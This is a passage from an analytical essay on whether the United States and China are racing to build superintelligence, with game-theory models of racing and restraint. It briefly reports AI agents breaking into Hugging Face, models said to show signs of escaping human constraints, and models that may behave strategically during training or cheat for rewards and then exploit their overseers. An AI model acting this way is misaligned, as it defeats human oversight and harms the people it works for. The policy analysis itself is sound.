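The two countries would also have to agree on what justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare everyday AI services and target only "destabilizing" projects, but they admit that defining the threshold is a "wicked" problem, one with no clean technical solution. They particularly worry about AI that does AI research without human help. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already speeding up progress across the industry. If that counts as a bid for dominance, sabotage is already justified. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much more automation would count. The leading country would want a higher threshold than its rival.

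Sabotage could also start a war. A threat deters only people who know about it, but the mildest attacks work by going unnoticed. Training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so a government might miss an attack on its project or blame its rival for an accident. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, a dangerously unstable situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still find deterrence promising because it would slow both countries down, but they doubt it could stop AI progress permanently.

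Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to make the standoff safer. Countries could tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified. They could also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Several of these measures need an agreement, just as the United States and the Soviet Union needed a treaty in 1972 to limit their missile defences. So even if the United States and China end up threatening each other's AI projects, they may still need to negotiate.

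### Whether a lead is worth having

Being first is worth much less if the lead doesn't last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. A batch of Chinese models released around Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, military advantage may depend less on having the best model than on deploying AI quickly, and the American military can take more than a year to certify a model and its vendor. Bauschard adds that a country can lead in cyberattack while trailing in robotics or manufacturing, so there may be no single lead to win.

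These are good reasons not to panic about a small gap between today's models, but they would be weaker in an intelligence explosion. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* grants that even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence. We can't tell from past competition between chatbots whether that will happen.

A lead in capability is also useless without control, and Brakel points out that Aschenbrenner himself called controlling much smarter systems an unsolved problem. Bauschard finds the same difficulty in an essay by Amodei, who warns that AI might escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will obey the government that has it. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the potential advantage of superintelligence very seriously, think a full-speed intelligence explosion would probably lead to a loss of control.

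Aschenbrenner answers that a large lead would give the United States time to solve the problem. That works only if Washington is willing to give up some of that lead to work on safety. A government that believes "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, as Bessent put it, may not be willing to give up even a month of its lead.

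## Whether both countries really pursue superintelligence

Bessent and Aschenbrenner both describe China as trying to build the most powerful AI first. Chinese companies do want to build very capable AI, and Alibaba, one of the largest, has said since September 2025 that it is aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government has not stated that goal, and its policies mostly promote the use of AI in the rest of the economy. The American government talks about winning, but it has never clearly said that winning means reaching superintelligence.

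### American companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. That summer, Meta founded Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, and Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone. In November, Mustafa Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within set limits and under human control.

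Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the word "superintelligence" less. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build AGI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in October 2024 as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to run as millions of copies, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even if one copy only matched the best humans, millions working together, much faster than people do, would probably count as superintelligence.

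By 2026 some of the people building these systems sounded worried. On 6 September OpenAI published an essay on "alien minds" by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), Pachocki thinks engineers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that no laboratory has worked out how to monitor and align such minds. He credited AI's progress mainly to more computing power, and OpenAI was still buying more of it.

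Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown that month, but none of them gave up the goal of superintelligence. Their slogan was "pace the frontier", which The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) called "incredibly hollow".

### Chinese companies

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made his company's ambition explicit at its annual cloud computing conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. He said that AGI now appeared inevitable and was only a beginning, because AI would later become artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full speech in English.

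Wu expected this to happen in three stages. In the first, AI learned from what people had written until it could reason and hold a conversation. He thought AI had reached the second, in which people set the goals and it pursues them with software and other tools.

In the third stage, AI would learn directly from the world and improve itself. Wu gave the example of a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. An AI with all the data from its cars might design a better one. The AI would also build its own training systems and redesign its own models. Technology would then advance faster than anyone could imagine.

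This is close to the intelligence explosion that worries many American researchers, but Wu did not mention losing control of it. He was "optimistic about the future" and imagined everyone having the equivalent of 100 advanced chips working for them around the clock. Alibaba's stated ambition is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company wants superintelligence, but it is no evidence that the company fears the technology.

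The speech surprised people who follow Chinese technology. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) observes that the heads of big Chinese companies like to talk about "empowering thousands of industries" and rarely about surpassing humans. But Wu meant the message to last, and he described the path to ASI again in November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, as Zhang (2025) reports in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*.

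Wu also had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence. He predicted that the world might end up with only five or six "super AI clouds", networks of data centres large enough to run this kind of AI, and Alibaba is China's largest cloud company. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in NBC News's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that Alibaba had set itself a grandiose goal but "in reality, they're selling cloud services". He may be right, but Microsoft and Google sell cloud services too, and a company can profit from talking about superintelligence while still wanting to build it.

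China's other leading developers have mostly talked about AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal, and Yang Zhilin has said much the same of Moonshot. In January 2025, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, started a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research.

Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of recent Chinese statements. Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they take seriously AI that can match people, but not yet AI that far surpasses them.

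The difference may not matter much in practice. A model that trains its successor without human help would be the start of Wu's third stage, whether or not Zhipu calls the result superintelligence.

### Money, chips and models

American companies have put far more money behind their ambitions. In 2025, Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $17 billion a year. Stargate, the data centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, planned to spend $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Companies do not always spend what they announce, but Stargate's planned annual spending was about seven times that of Alibaba, the Chinese company with the most explicit ambition.

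China also lacks the most advanced chips for training AI. Yang Jianlei (2026) admits that China still depends on others for them in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay for a Communist Party magazine. Electricity is less of a problem, since China has the world's largest power industry.

Alibaba is trying to make up the difference itself. In September 2026 it announced what it called the most powerful AI chip in China, along with plans to train a new model and expand its data centres (Chan Ho-Him, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*).

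Chinese companies' lower spending on superintelligence doesn't show that they want it less, because a company that can't get enough chips has to economise whatever its goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of other goals partly to such constraints and partly to the government's priorities. We would learn how much of the difference is a choice if the constraints went away.

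The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in their spending. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it came fourth of 189 models in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used the same company's tests to calculate that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

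That may understate the American lead, because outsiders can test only the models that companies release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on the company's flagship model and a more capable one that it had not yet released, as Zhong Yan (2026) notes in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article for the website of the Party journal Qiushi.

A small gap also doesn't show that China is trying to get to superintelligence first. Yang thinks Chinese researchers are good at improving on others' ideas and weaker at finding new ones. If so, China could stay a few months behind for years without planning to lead. But if American companies built superintelligence, China might not be far behind.

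DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published the weights of their best models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone, including the Pentagon, can download the weights and run the models. This is only weak evidence that the companies aren't racing to build superintelligence. A company that expected its next model to determine who rules the world would be unlikely to give away its current one. But publishing weights is also a good way to win customers from a richer competitor, and Meta, which openly wants superintelligence, published the weights of a version of its strongest model in August 2026.

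### What Beijing wants

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread the use of AI. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets without building a model better than today's.

The Five-Year Plan that began in 2026 continues the policy. In the passage Yang quotes, the planners want to use China's data, complete range of industries and many places to apply AI to "deepen and expand" AI Plus and so raise productivity. Yang adds that people really want AI to be a technical system that extends human abilities, not "another kind of mind". Pachocki thinks OpenAI is already building such a mind.

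Xi Jinping took a similar position in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called AI a new engine of economic growth and said it should be "a trusted tool for humanity" that always remains under human control. None of his four proposals mentioned AGI or superintelligence.

Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership, did call for attention to AGI's development in April 2023, and several local governments have announced policies on it. But the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as existing chatbots. No known official Chinese text makes superintelligence a national goal.

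Several Chinese sources describe the danger, usually without using the word "superintelligence". In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published a safety framework that did not rule out AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction, and blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

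Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

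The warning takes up one sentence of a long article, next to worries about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and poor countries falling behind. Qing does not ask anyone to slow down, and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. Some readers take the Chinese phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some think the article reflects only the journal's views. It would be a mistake to treat one sentence as a new policy, but editors at a journal like this one choose their words carefully.

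Officials and researchers close to the government know the technical arguments too. Fan Yaolin (2026), who works at a research centre under China's industry ministry, writes in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* that models may behave strategically when they have information about their training. Fan adds that a model that learns to cheat for rewards may go on to exploit the people overseeing it. Fan concludes that society should want AGI only if people can trace what it does and correct its mistakes.

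*Superintelligence development*, an interview in the state newspaper China Daily, does use the word superintelligence. The interviewee worries that superintelligence could turn out "super-malevolent", though the newspaper notes that these views are not necessarily its own.

Chinese leaders also fear AI's effects at home. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, reportedly warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026)). The Straits Times column similarly suggests that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A government with this fear might be content with AI that obeys only the government. But a superintelligence that obeyed nobody would also end Party rule, so this fear could instead lead Beijing to want limits.

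### What Washington wants

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims to achieve American dominance in AI by cutting regulation, building data centres and getting other countries to buy American technology. These measures would help companies sell office software as well as build superintelligence, so on their own they don't show that the administration is pursuing superintelligence.

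Trump's own statements vary. In a clip that opens Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, he says that AI may be bigger than the internet and that "we are leading China by a lot". In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". His order renaming every federal AI programme an "SI" programme doesn't clarify his position, because it didn't change what any of them does.

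Zhou reports that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss transferring about 5% of their shares to a body the government would choose. If they transferred the shares, Washington would own part of several companies that are trying to build superintelligence and would profit if they succeeded. That would bring the government closer to adopting the companies' ambition than anything in the Action Plan does.

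Neither government has clearly made superintelligence its goal. But the American government is closer to the companies that have, and it talks about AI as a contest with one winner. Chinese leaders mostly talk about AI as a way to grow the economy.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race between the two countries went far beyond the evidence about China. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made the same case in an essay for The Wire China.

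They had three main pieces of evidence. First, most of the influential advisers to China's leaders did not expect AGI soon, and thought that current methods were promising but probably not enough to produce it. Second, the leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. Third, there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. After Zhipu and DeepSeek nearly matched the best Western models in 2024, the government could have paid them to pursue AGI, but it chose to promote AI Plus instead.

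Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concluded that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China to justify it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on another paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies spread the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk" of AI.

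They also thought that China was eager to cooperate on AI risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* agrees that the two countries want different things, and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

A critic could reply that the aims of Chinese companies and the Chinese state have moved closer to the American ones since then. Alibaba now wants to build superintelligence, and Zhipu wants to build models that train themselves. The Party's own journal has published writing about an intelligence explosion, which suggests that not everyone in Beijing still thinks AGI is far away. Yang's essay calls for a "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and talent on a few technologies, to support AI research that is too slow and risky for companies.

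I find the first point convincing about companies. The 2025 claim that only Americans talk about building superintelligence is now out of date. Chinese advisers' beliefs have probably changed too, given how fast AI improved in 2026, though the Qiushi article shows only that some people near the top take rapid AI self-improvement seriously.

The claim about state policy has held up much better. Chan was still saying in April 2026 that AGI was not the goal, and Xi's speech in July was about growth and control. Yang wants the state's help mainly for chips, software and basic research, which China would need for AI Plus even if no one there were pursuing superintelligence. Qing describes an intelligence explosion as something to fear and does not suggest that China should start one.

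Ó hÉigeartaigh is also still right that American companies benefit from the race story, though they would have benefited just as much if it had been true.

### If only one government wants it

If Washington comes to share its companies' ambition to build superintelligence and Beijing does not, the argument for agreement based on a common danger gets weaker, because China would have no project of its own to give up in exchange for American restraint. Chinese officials may also pay less attention to a danger that seems to come from abroad.

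The Chinese evidence doesn't quite fit the idea that both countries are pursuing superintelligence. Official writers have said more about losing control of AI than about wanting superintelligence. A government can worry about a technology because it doesn't expect to gain from it, so Beijing might recognise the danger of losing control of AI without seeking superintelligence itself.

An agreement might also require Beijing to give up very little, depending on what it banned. If the two countries agreed not to let AI train its successors without human involvement, Zhipu would have to change its plans, but a factory that used AI to inspect car parts would be unaffected. A low limit on the computing power in any data centre would also hold back AI Plus, which needs data centres. China would have good reason to accept the first restriction and refuse the second, so that choice would reveal little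 about whether it secretly wanted superintelligence.

If Americans are racing to stop China from building superintelligence first, an agreement that neither country will build it would give them what they need, and it shouldn't matter to them that China found the promise easy to make. Some Americans would still object that only they were giving up something they wanted, and as a bargain this does look unfair.

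Whether the United States races to build superintelligence can depend on what it believes about China's ambitions. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States goes ahead only because it thinks China is too likely to build a superintelligence otherwise. If American officials learned that Beijing wasn't trying, they might do better to hold back, even without an agreement.

Beijing could still decide to pursue superintelligence. Its AI Plus initiative funds data centres, chips and engineers that a superintelligence project could later use. If Chinese leaders saw an American company getting close to superintelligence, they might decide within months to build it too, and an American lead of a few months would then look very small. An agreement that China had signed because it was indifferent to superintelligence might not last after such a change.

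### What would settle it

Neither further speeches nor large data centres will settle whether both countries are really pursuing superintelligence. A company needs large data centres to serve millions of customers, whether or not it is trying to build superintelligence.

It would be more useful to know how the companies use their chips. If Alibaba or Moonshot used most of its scarce chips to train bigger models and automate its own research, and turned away paying customers to do so, it would be hard to argue that the company was only selling cloud services. If nearly all of the chips went to customers, Sheehan's view of Alibaba would look right.

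The clearest sign that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence would be an order that gave the country's best chips to one or two laboratories and told them to build AGI. Beijing might try to hide such a project, but it would probably also stop those laboratories from publishing their model weights, which foreigners would notice. New AI Plus targets for how well models do research would be another sign, since the present targets measure how many people use AI.

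The same tests apply to the United States. The commission that advises Congress has already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and Congress could fund one. If it did, the United States would have the kind of state programme that Americans have feared China might have.

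## How beliefs about the prize and the danger change the incentives

Even if we knew that both countries were pursuing superintelligence, we wouldn't know whether they would race or hold back. Aschenbrenner expects governments that believe in superintelligence to race, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they would do better to cooperate. Both arguments can be valid, because they start from different beliefs about how much winning is worth and how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much those beliefs matter.

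### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each betrays the other even though they would both do better by keeping quiet. Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research institute, developed the game in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

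Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the two countries' situation as an assurance game, in which a side prefers to defect only if it isn't confident that the other will cooperate. The game is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Some AI executives describe their own position this way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

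In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back, so an agreement would have to change what each side gains, for example by punishing whoever broke it. In an assurance game, a government would hold back if it had enough evidence that its rival would too.

*Against racing to AGI* describes the people it criticises as seeing the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma", also known as an assurance game or stag hunt. Two countries could also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such situations, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts.

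### A worked example

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both, and each gets 40 if both hold back. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

A country that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q + 0.1, because each has less time for safety. If they avoid catastrophe, each has an equal chance of winning. The table shows what a country can expect on average.

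| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 40 | −100q |
| Country races | 100 − 200q | 35 − 150q |

A country that races alone gets 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. It fails with probability q, so its expected payoff is 100 − 200q. If both countries race, the probability of failure rises to q + 0.1, and each country has half of the remaining 0.9 − q chance of winning safely. Each therefore expects 50(0.9 − q) − 100(q + 0.1), or 35 − 150q. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 if the rival succeeds and −100 if the rival fails.

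If the rival holds back, racing is better when 100 − 200q is more than 40, that is, when q is below 0.3. If the rival races, racing is better when 35 − 150q is more than −100q, that is, when q is below 0.7.

When q is below 0.3, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 0.2, for example, both race and expect 5 each, although they would get 40 each if both held back. Between 0.3 and 0.7 they are in an assurance game, in which each country's best choice is to do what its rival does. Above 0.7, each country does better by holding back even if the other races, so neither needs an agreement to hold back.

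The assurance game requires less trust as the danger grows. At q = 0.35, a country should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will too. At q = 0.4 it needs to be 43% sure, and at q = 0.5 only 20%. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore still hold back if both thought the danger was great enough.

Suppose that winning is worth 200 instead of 100. A lone racer expects 200 − 300q, and the two thresholds rise to about 0.53 and 0.8. At q = 0.4, a country whose rival held back would expect 80 from racing instead of 20. Mutual restraint is still worth 40, so it is no longer stable. Both countries race and expect 0 each, even though neither has become less worried about catastrophe.

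A shared ambition to build superintelligence can make agreement easier or harder, because it can raise both the prize and the danger. Someone who comes to believe that superintelligence is possible may decide that winning is worth much more than they thought, and also that the winner might lose control. If the countries start with a prize of 100 and q = 0.2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the new belief doubles the prize and raises q to 0.6, they move into an assurance game, and an agreement becomes possible. But if they start with q = 0.4, and the belief doubles the prize and raises q only to 0.5, they move from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

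With the prize at 100, making the catastrophe twice as bad lowers the thresholds to 0.2 and 0.5. A government may also value mutual restraint more because it can get most of what it wants from ordinary AI. China's AI Plus policy suggests Beijing might. If restraint were worth 70 to both countries instead of 40, the lower threshold would fall from 0.3 to 0.15.

### When only one side sees the danger

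Suppose the prize is 100 again, but one country believes that q is 0.4 and the other believes that it is 0.2. The less worried country races whatever its rival does. The more worried country would hold back if it could expect its rival to do the same, but it can't. Its expected payoff is −40 if it holds back and −25 if it races, so it races too, even though it believes there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe when both race.

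Making the more worried country more afraid would change nothing until it believed q was above 0.7. Then it would hold back, and its rival would race alone. For both to hold back, the less worried country has to change its mind, and each country has to know what the other believes. If both believed q was 0.4, but each thought the other believed it was 0.2, they would still race.

Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. For this, Washington and Beijing must both recognise the danger, and each must be able to tell that the other has recognised it.

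### Knowing how close a rival is

However, it can be dangerous for rivals to know too much about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A safety level of 0.7 gives the winner's AI a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

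A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters compared with skimping on safety.

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, both choose full safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, so there is no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a dangerous winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also have a reason to cut corners on safety if they see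 that they are nearly level.

If the teams' capabilities are public, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found a more important exception. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race between two states in which luck also matters, and they call the race more "decisive" the less luck affects the outcome. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 99% of the time at a decisiveness of 10.

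One study found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In one of its simulations, this happened at a decisiveness of about 6. In less decisive races, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and public knowledge helps because a state that learns it is far behind can stop competing.

People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think small leads will matter a great deal. If the US and Chinese governments both came to expect one, they would see the race as highly decisive, and learning that they were only a few months apart could make them less careful. The same news might be harmless, or even reassuring, if both governments saw AI as an ordinary industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could raise the risk for this reason.

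They also give examples of how secrecy can be dangerous. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. They chose their examples to illustrate the model, so the examples don't test it, but this one shows that a government can race to close a gap that doesn't exist.

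How hostile the rivals are can matter as much as what they know. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Racing to the Precipice*, disaster is no worse than defeat for a team with an enmity of 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a state that pauses takes no such risk. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

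The result depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win safely. If the two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and luck matters fairly little, the formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds. When the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

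The incentives change when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead is slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing. The leader will probably win even if it pauses and its rival races, so it pauses once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower's best hope is to cut corners, so it won't join the pause until the catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "Subversion".

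China is probably the follower, so in this model it would be harder to persuade than the United States. Bessent thinks China is willing to talk because it is behind. That view fits better with an agreement that would let China catch up, which a pause in this model would not do.

The word "moratorium" in the paper's subtitle is also a little misleading. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, but more slowly and without risk. This is closer to careful development than to the ban the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. A state that wanted superintelligence would give up less under such a pause than under a ban, so the model probably makes a real ban look easier to agree on than it would be.

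The researchers also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as very damaging. Their evidence comes largely from open letters, polls of Americans, and steps that the American and British governments took in 2023 and 2024. It provides little information about what Beijing believes, and the worked example shows that fear in one country is not enough for a moratorium.

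*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a country waits or deploys its AI. The harm falls on every country alike, so it cancels out when a country compares its options.

In the worked example, this could be right when the rival is racing. Holding back then reduces a country's chance of catastrophe by only 0.1. Without that reduction, holding back would make the country no safer, so it would always race, however bad the catastrophe. But if the rival were holding back, racing would create a danger that did not exist before, and the harm from a catastrophe would still be a reason not to race. The argument therefore works best for a government that has already decided its rival won't stop.

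Abraham and colleagues also assume that a country can't reduce the risk by holding back alone. In their model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear the full harm from the extra risk. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, the country gains 30 by accelerating. If its loss from the extra risk is less than 30, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is greater, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too.

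### Gradual races and many companies

In the simplest models, each country makes one decision, AI arrives all at once, and nobody can respond to what a rival does. Real governments can change course as they learn more, and companies release new AI systems every few months.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the two countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. A country that accelerates may then face a rival that accelerates for the rest of the race. Careful development may also bring better returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Both reasons for caution matter less when AGI seems close. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round instead of 50%, the interim benefits of caution need to be only a ninth as large to outweigh the same temptation to accelerate. So two governments that agree about the prize and the danger may still find it harder to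 cooperate if they both think AGI will arrive soon.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI progress as gradual. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

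They find three ranges of risk, much like those in the worked example. When the risk is low, firms race. When it is high, firms can limit their speed to that of safety research, and racing at full speed no matter what is not an equilibrium. In between, either can happen. In one example, the firms' own progress raises their profits twice as fast as a rival's progress lowers them, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. The middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 on the model's scale of risk. If safety research advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed, that range would run from 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

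In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new system for longer can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Knowledge was dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams chose a safety level once and could not react. For governments that can react, learning quickly that a rival has sped up may do more good than harm. But it can also give each government a reason to let the other stop first, as Fudenberg and Koh find for firms in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent. If the firms have little trust in each other, both keep going until disaster strikes.

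*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the US–China race as a series of games and suggests that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

Most of these models also treat a country as a single decision-maker, although the companies inside it are racing too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Two governments could therefore be in an assurance game with each other while their companies are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would then have to trust its rival and be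 able to restrain its own companies.

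## What American and Chinese scientists have agreed in unofficial talks

In the models, two governments that both fear a catastrophe may still race if neither knows what the other fears. Scientists in the two countries have found it easier to learn each other's fears. In October 2023, four scientists brought together colleagues from China and the West at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to compare their worries about advanced AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu.

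That meeting began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four more followed by April 2026, and each produced a joint statement. Yao, Bengio and Russell signed all five. The statements leave little doubt that some leading scientists in both countries share the same fears, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone with power has acted in response.

### Five meetings

The Ditchley group called for "coordinated global action" on AI safety research and governance, because uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the statement on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. Most of the signatories were academics, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme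 risks* lists none who ran a major AI company. That autumn several Chinese academics who attended the summit, including Yao, signed more specific demands for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced AI, instant shutdown procedures, and 30% of developers' research budgets to go to safety.

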